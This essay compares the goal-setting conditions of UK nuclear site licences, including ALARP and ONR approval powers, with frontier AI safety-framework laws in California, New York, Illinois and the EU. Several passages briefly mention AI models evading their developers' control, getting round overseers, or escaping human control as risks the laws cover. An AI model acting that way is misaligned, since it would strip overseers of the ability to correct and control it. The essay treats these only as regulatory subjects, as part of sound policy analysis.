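# Goal-setting licence conditions or fixed technical rules for frontier AI

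## How UK nuclear licence conditions work

Regulators of dangerous industries can write a legal duty in two broad ways. A goal-setting duty states a result or a standard of care and leaves the company to choose how to meet it. Writers on regulation also call such duties goal-based, non-prescriptive or principle-based. A prescriptive rule fixes a specific action, method, limit or deadline. Most safety law mixes the two, in proportions that vary considerably by industry and country.

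Lawmakers now have to choose how to regulate frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The abilities of these models change within months. A legislature can specify particular tests and safeguards, or it can require developers to keep their models safe and set out their own methods for doing so. Britain has regulated its nuclear industry mainly in the second way for decades, through a specialist regulator, and how that system works is worth understanding in some detail before anyone copies it.

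### The site licence and its 36 conditions

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires a site licence to install or operate a nuclear reactor or certain other plants, such as those that make nuclear fuel. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants these licences in Great Britain. According to ONR's guide for applicants, *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a licence goes to one named company for one defined site, has no expiry date and cannot pass to another company. ONR must attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety, and it may vary or revoke any of them at any time.

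ONR could in principle write different conditions for each site, but in practice it attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence (*The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, 39 Essex Chambers, 2026). The Sizewell B power station, GE Healthcare's site at Amersham and the naval dockyard at Devonport all operate under very nearly the same text. This is possible because most of the text does not specify methods. Eighteen of the 36 conditions contain the phrase "make and implement adequate arrangements", followed by a subject such as training, emergencies, maintenance or radioactive waste.

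The full wording is in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017). The table sets three goal-setting conditions above three that fix a specific act.

| Condition | Operative words: the licensee shall... | What the licensee still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2, site access | "make and implement adequate arrangements to prevent unauthorised persons from entering the site" | Guards, passes, cameras, patrols, and how many of each |
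| 17, management systems | "establish and implement management systems which give due priority to safety" | Nearly everything |
| 23, safety case | "produce an adequate safety case to demonstrate the safety of that operation" | The argument, the evidence and the operating limits |
| 2, site boundary | "mark the boundaries of the site by fences or other appropriate means" | The kind of marker |
| 13, safety committee | "appoint at least seven persons as members of a nuclear safety committee" | Whom to appoint, though ONR can object to a name |
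| 5, nuclear material sent elsewhere in the UK or abroad | keep the record "for 30 years from the date of despatch" | Nothing, unless ONR approves another period |

The safety case in condition 23 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is safe enough. The licensee writes and owns it. Condition 13 also requires five committee members to attend each meeting, at least one of them independent of the licensee's operation, and the full record to reach ONR within 14 days. Checking the number of people on the committee takes no expertise.

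Condition 1 lists definitions but does not define "adequate". The licensee in effect proposes what counts as adequate when it writes its arrangements, and ONR then accepts the proposal or finds it insufficient.

### One condition, step by step

Condition 17 covers management systems. A management system is the set of policies, procedures and responsibilities by which a company runs itself, including who may authorise a job, who checks it, and what happens when safety conflicts with the production schedule.

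The company starts drafting its arrangements before it holds a licence. ONR treats condition 17 as one of eight "building block" conditions, along with those on training, qualified staff and the safety committee. An applicant must have its arrangements for all eight fully developed when it applies. Arrangements for later activities, such as running the reactor, can follow.

ONR's inspectors then assess what the company has written, using ONR's *Management systems and quality management arrangements* (2025), a guide that collects what British, European and international nuclear bodies expect of a good system. An inspector would want to see, for example, that the system sets out who takes decisions, when and how, that it covers contractors whose work affects safety, and that someone analyses the effect on safety before changing the system itself. A company can start from the general ISO quality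 standards, which firms in many industries use, but ONR wants it to add nuclear practice. ONR writes the guide for its own staff and warns companies not to treat it as a prescriptive set of legal requirements.

The condition also requires the licensee to implement its arrangements, so ONR next checks whether people do what the document describes. Before granting a licence, it may ask for a period of shadow working, in which the applicant operates as though the licence were already in force, finds and fixes what fails, and tries again. ONR considers how the arrangements performed when deciding whether to grant the licence. A newly formed company can expect the most shadow working, while an established licensee that only wants to extend its site boundary may need none. After granting the licence, ONR assigns the site a nominated safety inspector, and the licensee must hand over any quality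 records ONR specifies.

ONR can demand changes at each of these points. If it finds shortfalls in an application, it tells the company what they are, gives it a chance to fix them, and refuses the licence if that fails. The company has no statutory right of appeal, but it may ask ONR to review its process or seek judicial review. Once the licence is in force, a licensee is in breach if its arrangements are inadequate or its staff ignore them. ONR can then enforce the condition, with prosecution as a last resort.

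Under the third and fourth paragraphs of the condition, ONR may require the licensee to submit any part of its management system for approval. From then on, the licensee may not alter that part unless ONR approves the alteration. A procedure that the company chose freely and could have changed at any time thus becomes a fixed rule for that company. Most of the goal-setting conditions contain similar paragraphs, and several also let ONR forbid the next stage of a project until it consents.

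### ALARP and gross disproportion

General health and safety law mostly determines how far a licensee must go on safety. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, every employer must protect its workers and other people from risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Inspectors usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and ONR treats the two phrases as one test. A few licence conditions state this test themselves, such as condition 34 on leaks of radioactive material. Condition 23 does not, but inspectors expect an adequate safety case to demonstrate that risks are ALARP, as set out in ONR's October 2025 guide, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*.

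The test goes back to a 1949 court case, Edwards v National Coal Board. The company weighs the sacrifice that the next available safety measure would require, in money, time or trouble, against the risk it would remove. It may decline the measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the gain, so a measure is still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the gain.

No court has fixed a figure for gross disproportion. The best-known numbers come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. John Locke, a former Director General of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's general workplace safety regulator), suggested there a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk is low and around ten where it is higher.

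Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has 20 years left to run and that a certain accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. The accident would do £500 million of harm, counting deaths, clean-up and damage to the local economy. A new safety system would cut the chance to 1 in 100,000. The sum, ignoring any discount for harm that lies in the future, goes like this:

- The yearly chance falls by 0.0001 − 0.00001 = 0.00009.
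- That is worth 0.00009 × £500 million = £45,000 a year.
- Over 20 years it comes to £900,000.

A company that only compared costs with benefits would refuse to pay more than £900,000. Under Locke's factors for the public, it must spend up to about £1.8 million if the risk is low and up to about £9 million if the risk is higher. It would therefore have to fit a £1.5 million system in either case, but could decline a £12 million one. For a £5 million system, the answer depends on which factor applies, and an inspector and a company could easily disagree about that.

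The company may count profit lost because of the work as part of its sacrifice, for instance if it must shut the reactor. If the reactor was going to stop for a month anyway and the work adds three days, the company may count only the profit lost in those three days.

ONR holds every dutyholder (the company on which the legal duty falls) to the same standard whatever its size or resources, so a licensee with £3 million in the bank must provide the £5 million system just as a richer one would. As a narrow exception, the guide sometimes allows difficulties in setting priorities, or in having the means to do the work, to count as "time" or "trouble".

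This arithmetic can mislead because the answer depends heavily on the inputs. If the accident in the example were ten times as likely, at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the new system still cut the chance by nine-tenths, the benefit would be £9 million. The company would then have to install the £12 million system it was entitled to refuse, even at the lowest factor. Partly for this reason, ONR wants a cost-benefit sum to come with a test of how sensitive it is to its inputs, and does not accept the sum as sufficient by itself. Nor can a favourable sum excuse an intolerable risk or poor engineering. Most ALARP cases don't need a cost-benefit sum, and the main questions are what more the company could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it.

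### Relevant good practice

For most hazards, the industry already knows which controls normally reduce the risk to ALARP in similar circumstances. ONR calls these controls "relevant good practice", and a licensee that adopts them properly will usually satisfy an inspector without further analysis. ONR uses the same idea to interpret other open-ended words, such as "adequate".

"Good" here means good enough. ONR tells inspectors that best practice goes beyond what the law requires and that they should not normally consider it. Relevance also takes judgement, because a practice that suits one plant may be wrong for another.

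Good practice comes from several places, and ONR ranks them by the weight they would probably carry in court:

1. Approved Codes of Practice, which have a special status in statute.
2. Guidance that regulators publish, including ONR's own guides for inspectors.
3. Other written sources, such as standards from national and international bodies, industry guidance and publications of professional institutes.
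4. Unwritten practice that an industry has followed for a long time.

The concept has no legal basis. It appears in no statute, and ONR describes it as regulatory policy. A licensee may take another approach if it can show that the result still meets the legal duty. In practice, this freedom is limited. ONR may ask for evidence that the alternative reduces risk equally well, and it does not usually accept less protection than current good practice gives. A court would probably find ONR's view persuasive, although the court makes the final decision.

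As knowledge and technology change, so do good practice and the level of control that inspectors expect, while the licence stays the same. ONR expects the owner of an old plant to compare it with modern good practice, including standards that did not exist when the plant was built. If rebuilding is not reasonably practicable, the owner must still look for partial improvements.

All of this depends on having similar circumstances to learn from. ONR states that the concept is "less helpful for novel or unusual circumstances". In those cases existing practice is usually only a starting point, and the licensee has to build a more detailed demonstration of its own, searching more widely for options and comparing them more rigorously. The less experience there is to draw on, the more work the company has to do, and the harder the inspector's job becomes, because there is less to compare the company's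 case with.

### The nine numerical targets

ONR's inspectors use its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014, revised 2020) to help them judge safety cases. It contains nine numerical targets, each covering a different kind of risk to workers or the public, from normal running or from accidents. Each target has an upper figure, the Basic Safety Level, above which risk is "unacceptable", and a lower one, the Basic Safety Objective, below which risk is "broadly acceptable". Society will tolerate risk in the wide band between them for the sake of the benefits.

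The band is based on older work by the Health and Safety Executive about the risks people accept in ordinary life and in dangerous jobs. The Executive set the upper boundary at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, and the lower boundary at 1 in a million for both.

ONR is now revising the book as part of a wider reform of the regime, under way since 2025. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final version. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), also has nine measures: three for normal operation, one for the faults that designers must plan for and five for the remaining risk from accidents. Some of the accident figures follow. A millisievert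 is a unit of radiation dose.

| Measure in the 2026 draft | Upper figure | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|
| Death of any one person, on or off the site, from accidents | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Accidents at one facility that give someone off the site 0.1 to 1 millisievert | once a year | 1 in 100 a year |
| Accidents at one facility that give someone off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
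| Accidents at the site that kill 100 people or more, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Worse outcomes have to be rarer. A licensee estimates how often each outcome would occur, using models of how equipment and people fail, and the inspector compares these estimates with the table.

ONR uses these figures to decide where to spend its effort, not as legal limits. Above the upper figure, inspectors expect urgent action, and a plant may keep operating only if the dutyholder can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. Inspectors then look for a plan to reduce the risk as quickly as is reasonably practicable. Below the lower figure, they will not usually press for more. The ALARP duty applies at every level of risk, so a plant can meet every target and still break the law because the dutyholder refused a cheap improvement.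 ONR also accepts that a risk may be unacceptable even though the dutyholder has reduced it to ALARP.

The draft renames the numerical targets "risk indicators" and the objectives "regulatory focus levels", perhaps because people kept reading the old names as limits. According to ONR, the focus levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". By contrast, the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 set statutory limits on the dose a person may receive, and exceeding one is unlawful however reasonable the employer has been.

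### From goals to rules

Driving law contains both kinds of rule. A 30 miles per hour limit is a prescriptive rule, which a driver can check on the speedometer and a police officer can check with a radar gun. The duty to drive with due care is goal-setting. It covers fog, ice and children on the pavement, which a speed limit does not, but a driver may learn exactly what it required only when an officer or a court disagrees with him. Some rules fall between the two. "Drive so that you can stop within the distance you can see to be clear" sets no speed but is much more specific than "take care". In Britain the limit and the duty apply on the same road, so a driver doing 25 in thick fog can obey the limit and still breach the duty.

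Goal-setting and fixed rules are therefore two ends of a scale, and nuclear conditions fall all along it. The bare duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable is near the goal-setting end. Conditions that require adequate arrangements and fix some of their contents are a little further along. Under condition 11, for instance, the licensee writes its own emergency plan, but it must rehearse the plan and consult any local authority or other body whose help the plan requires. The requirements for seven committee members and a 30-year record are at the fixed-rule end.

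Condition 23 is harder to classify as goal-setting or as a fixed rule. It requires the safety case to identify the conditions and limits that keep an operation safe, such as a maximum temperature or pressure. The handbook calls these operating rules, and the licensee must comply with them at all times. For control room staff, an operating rule is therefore a fixed rule. But the licensee, not Parliament, works out the limits for its own plant as part of a goal-setting duty. Unless ONR has approved an operating rule, the licensee can revise it when the safety case changes.

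Who sets a numerical limit and who can change it therefore matter as much as whether there is one. Parliament, ONR or the company itself can set a limit. ONR does so under powers in the licence, such as condition 32, which lets it cap the quantity of radioactive waste on a site. Condition 2 covers most of the range from goal to fixed rule in five short paragraphs. The licensee must make adequate arrangements to keep intruders out, by whatever means it thinks best. ONR may require the licensee to submit those arrangements and may then bar changes to them. The licensee must also mark the boundary with fences or something equivalent and, if ONR so directs, put up a fence exactly where ONR specifies.

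## Frontier AI laws that require developers to write their own safety frameworks

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws that, without creating a licence, require the largest AI developers to write their own safety arrangements and follow them, roughly as condition 17 requires of a nuclear licensee. Developers usually call the resulting document a safety framework. It states which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for, at what level of capability it acts, and what safeguards it then applies.

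A law that makes frontier AI developers write their own safety frameworks can require much less than it seems to. Suppose a town council orders every restaurant to write, display and follow a hygiene plan. A restaurant that plans to wash its knives only on Fridays, and does so, has obeyed the order. Adding the word "adequate" to the order would let an inspector reject that plan, but only if the inspector has the power to judge whether plans are adequate.

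### California

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

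The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines quite narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute materially to it by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

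A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include:

- the capability thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside evaluators
- its protection of unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model
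- the risks from using its own models inside the company, including a model that gets round its overseers.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that it tells the Office about. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

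The legislature did not say how good the safeguards must be. The word "adequacy" appears once, in the fourth of the ten subjects, where the framework must describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it decides to release a model. The company itself judges what is adequate. "Reasonable" qualifies the reporting schedule, the internal channel for whistleblowers and the defence for a company that makes a false statement in good faith, but not the safeguards. "Due care" appears only in the legislature's opening findings, which do not bind developers and state that collective safety will partly depend on it.

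Industry practice also has a much weaker role than relevant good practice has in nuclear regulation. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework, and a developer that incorporates very little can apparently comply by saying so.

Nobody outside the company decides whether a California framework is good enough. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, by suing for a civil penalty when a large developer fails to publish a compliant document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A framework that leaves out one of the ten subjects does not comply, and the Attorney General might argue that one too vague to describe anything also fails to comply. Either case would be about how well the framework describes the safeguards, which could still be weak.

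The duty to comply with one's own framework makes a company's published promises legally binding. An operating rule under condition 23 is similar, but ONR can stop the licensee from changing it alone. A Californian developer that expects to miss a commitment can delete it and explain why within 30 days. The law also exposes a company to liability if it falls short of ambitious promises, but not if it keeps modest ones.

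California lawmakers chose this approach deliberately. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower" than that bill, with "a very light-touch approach". An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030 of whether developers followed their own protocols, according to another Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not.

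### New York's two versions

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the clearest example of the difference between the two kinds of duty, because the state enacted one kind and then replaced it with the other.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text that the legislature passed in June. That text required a large developer to write a safety and security protocol describing "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from broadly the same kinds of event as under California's law. The developer also had to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a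 model, and could not deploy it if doing so would create an unreasonable risk.

This was a duty of adequacy, and it needed no licence or specialist regulator. The Attorney General could sue, and a court would decide afterwards what had been reasonable, as it does with a careless driver. The Attorney General could see the protocol with almost no redactions and ask the court for an order as well as a penalty. Developers had to keep records of their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

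None of these provisions survived. Before Hochul signed the bill, lawmakers had agreed to pass her changes in the new year, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. The New York State Assembly's *A. 9449* then replaced the original article with one that follows SB 53 nearly word for word. Hochul signed this final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the phrases "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards", the ban on deployment, the Attorney General's access to the protocol and the provision for court orders. The word "adequacy" now appears only where it does in California's law, as something the developer reviews for itself.

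Some of the remaining differences from California are small. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, whereas California's law uses only "describes" and "approaches". A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has occurred, or of learning facts that make it reasonable to think so. It also needs the state's agreement to depart from a quarterly schedule for summaries of internal risk. The definition of an incident is narrower than in the original version, which counted the theft of model weights if it was evidence of increased risk. In both states' current laws, such a theft counts only if someone dies or suffers injury as a result, or if a catastrophe follows.

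New York has added an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, and it requires large developers to register. As with a licence, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, so a company can register without showing that its models are safe. The developer renews the statement every two years and pays a share of the office's costs. The section gives the office no power to refuse or cancel a statement, and a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

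The office, known as DIGIT, may still demand more of developers. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows it to make rules to implement the law and to consider extra reporting requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks, which they now only have to publish. A new state-backed centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The reviewers can criticise a weak framework, but neither body can reject it under the statute. The law doesn't require frameworks to be adequate, so a rule that implements it probably couldn't either.

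Spangler (2026) reported in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that Hochul has also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A kill switch requirement would be a fixed rule, and it would probably need new legislation, because the extra requirements the statute mentions are all about reporting and publication.

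Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked in October 2026, shows that the framework duty was last modified in April. In November the Attorney General set up a unit to lead enforcement.

### Illinois and its auditors

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. Large developers must create, implement and publish a framework and update it every year. The framework must cover much the same topics as in those two states, including risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluation and internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Large developers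 must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency.

Illinois SB 315 adds an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a move from transparency to verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* both describe an audit of the developer's compliance. Morrison Foerster calls the audits "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests a broader scope.

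If the auditor checks only compliance, he does half of an ONR inspector's job, because he does not judge whether the documents are good enough. In the restaurant example, he would confirm that someone washes the knives on Fridays. This check is still useful, because in California and New York the public mostly has to trust the developer's own account of whether it keeps to its framework, unless an employee comes forward or the Attorney General investigates. However, the developer hires the auditor, whereas a licensee cannot choose its inspector. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law.

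### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

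Cooley groups parts of the Act with the California and New York laws as generally requiring developers to assess and disclose how they manage risk. This description understates Article 55, which requires a developer to reduce the risk as well as describe its methods. But the article does not specify how far the developer must reduce it. The word "adequate" applies to cybersecurity, and "mitigate" has no qualifier.

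The Code of Practice fills much of this gap. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the European Commission, which published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" framework and sets criteria, with a margin for error, for deciding whether each systemic risk is "acceptable". The signatory may go ahead with a model only if the risks meet those criteria. It gives the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of finalising it, and reassesses the framework at least every 12 months. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. European regulators therefore see more of a framework than Californian officials, but the public may see less.

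A developer can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Either way, the developer first judges what is good enough, and the Commission can disagree. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is the closest of the four regimes to nuclear regulation, although a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval.

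### The laws beside the nuclear licence

| Regime | Who writes the arrangements | Standard they must meet | Who approves them | Who inspects | Can the state withdraw permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear site licence | Licensee | "Adequate" | ONR, before licensing and later for any part it chooses | ONR | Yes, ONR can revoke the licence |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | None for safeguards | Nobody | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | No permission required |
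| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | None for safeguards; description "in detail" | Nobody, though DIGIT and the Binghamton centre will review them | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | Developer must file a statement, which the office cannot cancel |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | Compliance | Nobody | Auditor hired by the developer, from 2028 | Developer must file a statement |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer, to the Code's outline if it signs | "Mitigate" in the Act; "acceptable" risk in the Code | Nobody in advance | AI Office | No licence, but the Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |

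Suppose a developer's framework promises safeguards against help with biological weapons only once a model can by itself guide a complete novice through every step, and most experts think this is far too late. The developer publishes the framework, follows it exactly and reports honestly. In California, the Attorney General would have no obvious case. An Illinois compliance auditor would presumably find that the developer had kept to its framework. Under New York's original text, the Attorney General could have told a court that the safeguards were not appropriate. In the EU, the AI Office could conclude that the developer had not mitigated the risk and demand changes, perhaps after the model was already on sale. Under a licence condition like number 17, the regulator could refuse permission to start.

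### Where there is no such law

The United States has no federal law of this kind. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 to establish a national policy on AI. The RAISE Act was signed eight days later, and Davis Wright Tremaine said it highlighted a growing conflict between state and federal regulation. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), written in late November, describes the three state laws as, for now, "a de facto national standard" for safety and incident reporting by the most advanced developers. It also notes that the incoming majorities in Congress had promised federal legislation.

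Britain, whose nuclear licence is the template here, has no frontier AI statute either. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with the companies that make them, and no law requires those companies to write a safety framework. The general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act covers AI companies, as it does every employer, but it is unclear how that duty would apply when someone outside the company uses a model to cause harm, and AI has no specialist regulator like ONR to work it out.

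## The case for goal-setting conditions

Supporters of goal-setting conditions want companies to choose their own safety methods and regulators to have the power to reject them. California and New York let companies choose their methods but give nobody the power to reject them. The argument for combining company choice with that power long predates AI and comes from factories and building sites.

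### The Robens report

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry, to review the whole law on safety at work. The committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), found nine groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations under them, and its main criticism was that there was too much law.

Much of this law was out of date. It still covered the cutting of files by hand (1903), the manufacture of felt hats (1902) and a lead-making process that nobody used any more. The regulations for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical industry. Officials couldn't keep up. New regulations took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one set took fifteen, according to *Reflections on Robens*, a retrospective written fifty years later.

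The rules also had little to do with most accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and counted 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 clearly involved a breach of regulations. According to the committee, more rules would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

The committee thought that detailed rules could even do harm. It blamed accidents mainly on apathy, and argued that a mass of regulations teaches people to see safety as the job of officials and inspectors. A foreman who believes this will fit the guard that the regulations require but won't look for hazards they leave out. The committee wanted the law to prescribe less and push companies to organise safety themselves. Its report led to the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974.

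The claim about apathy was controversial and rests mostly on the committee's impressions. The survey of construction sites shows that the rules missed most accidents, but it doesn't show that they made people careless. Robens was also dealing with hundreds of thousands of workplaces, far too many to inspect often, while only a handful of companies build frontier AI. The point about speed applies to AI much better. A five-year wait for a new regulation was already a problem for chemical works, and frontier models change within months.

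### Management-based regulation

In 2003, Cary Coglianese, an American law professor, and David Lazer named one form of this approach "management-based regulation". The regulator requires the company to manage its own risks by finding its hazards, planning how to control them and checking that the controls work. Condition 17 of the nuclear licence is a clear example. This duty differs slightly from a bare goal like "models shall be safe" because it requires the company to have a system as well as a good result.

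Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this idea to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A guardrail works on a road because engineers know where the road goes. Coglianese and Crum argue that regulation likewise depends on generalising about a fairly stable class of things whose problems have reasonably well-understood causes. AI systems differ greatly in design and use, they change quickly, and their faults can come from hardware, software, data or training.

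Some supporters of goal-setting conditions give the example of a rule that bans using race as a variable. Under that rule, a model can still learn to discriminate by using postcodes, which often correlate with race. The rule may even stop a developer from checking whether its model discriminates. These supporters accept fixed tests for narrow products, so they think an AI-assisted braking system should pass the same test as any other brakes.

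Much of this variety arises because people call many different things AI, from cancer screening to film recommendations, and a law limited to frontier models avoids some of it. But a single frontier model can do many of these jobs, so it is hard to see which test would be the equivalent of the braking test.

### Three recommendations for frontier AI

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument as it applies to frontier AI. Most of them work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. They think policymakers should decide separately for each requirement where it should sit between a broad goal and a specific rule. They recommend that policymakers do three things at the start.

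1. Require developers to meet broad goals, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". A few requirements can be specific already, such as the categories of information that a developer must report about a model. Most should stay fairly abstract, even in voluntary standards.
2. Have regulators and independent third parties watch closely how developers meet the goals. A developer might have to submit a safety case before it deploys a model, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Outsiders would test the models and check that companies had followed their own policies.
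3. Build up the regulator urgently, until its own staff can judge a safety case without outside help.

Schuett and colleagues expect the regime to become more rule-based over time, as good practice emerges and regulators learn. American nuclear regulation instead began with detailed rules and moved towards goals from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the accident at Three Mile Island and had come to seem too burdensome. But its regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators begin with less expertise than the industry, which is a reason to start from goals.

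### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind these recommendations. One is that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly. To write a good rule, a legislator has to know how the harm would happen. If the legislator guesses wrong, the rule may do nothing or forbid something harmless. Even a rule that is right for today's models may be wrong for the next one.

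The second assumption is that many safety practices are still immature. This adds to the first, because people can understand a danger well and still not know what to do about it. In 2024, for example, tests for dangerous capabilities were already central to companies' safety policies, but nobody had settled how best to run them. The EU's Code of Practice has since set out a fair amount of procedure, so the assumption is probably weaker now.

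Third, developers are best placed to invent better practices. They employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them more than universities do and can give them unrestricted access to models. OpenAI, for instance, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. This assumption is a reason to let the company choose its method. A company under a goal-setting duty gains by finding a cheaper or better safeguard, but one under a fixed rule has less reason to look because it must use the prescribed safeguard anyway.

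The fourth assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Competition pushes them to spend too little on safety, and much of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. As Schuett and colleagues admit, this could favour either goals or rules. A company that puts profit first may interpret a vague duty to suit itself, or it may follow a precise rule to the letter while defeating its purpose. The assumption does support close oversight, and without it the argument for goals could easily become a case for self-regulation.

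Fifth, regulators have less expertise and information than the companies, so they are likely to write bad rules. The companies should work out the details instead, and the regulator can learn from what they submit.

A regulator that knows too little to write rules may also know too little to judge a safety case. The argument for goal-setting conditions therefore depends heavily on the sixth assumption, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at setting detailed rules. This is plausible because checking work is often easier than doing it, but the checker needs all the relevant evidence, and a developer can leave inconvenient evidence out of a safety case. Schuett and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask independent experts for help, which would fill gaps in knowledge but would not by itself reveal what the company had left out.

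The seventh assumption is that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. An open-ended duty costs a company money because the company has to guess what the regulator will accept. A few companies worth billions can afford this, though a start-up might not be able to. Most AI companies would be outside the regime anyway, because their systems pose smaller and better understood risks.

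### A model licence condition

A condition on testing for dangerous capabilities, in the nuclear wording, might read like this:

> 1. The licensee must make and implement adequate arrangements to find and assess any capability of its models that could contribute to serious harm to the public, whether or not the licensee or the regulator has previously identified it.
> 2. The arrangements must apply during training, before and during internal use, before release, and for as long as the model remains available.
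> 3. The licensee must submit to the regulator for approval any parts of the arrangements that the regulator specifies, and must not alter an approved part without the regulator's approval.
> 4. If the licensee finds a capability that its arrangements do not cover, it must inform the regulator without delay and produce an adequate safety case for that capability.
> 5. If the regulator so specifies, the licensee must not begin or continue the training, use or release of a model without the regulator's consent.

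The condition does not name any test, capability or score.

Suppose a developer's arrangements cover three dangers: help with weapons, hacking and escape from human control. During training, a tester finds that the developer's new model can imitate a particular person on a live phone call well enough to fool that person's colleagues. A criminal could use it to pose as an engineer at the electricity grid and order power stations to disconnect. If the law required tests only for those three dangers, the developer could pass and release the model, and officials might have to amend the law before they could object.

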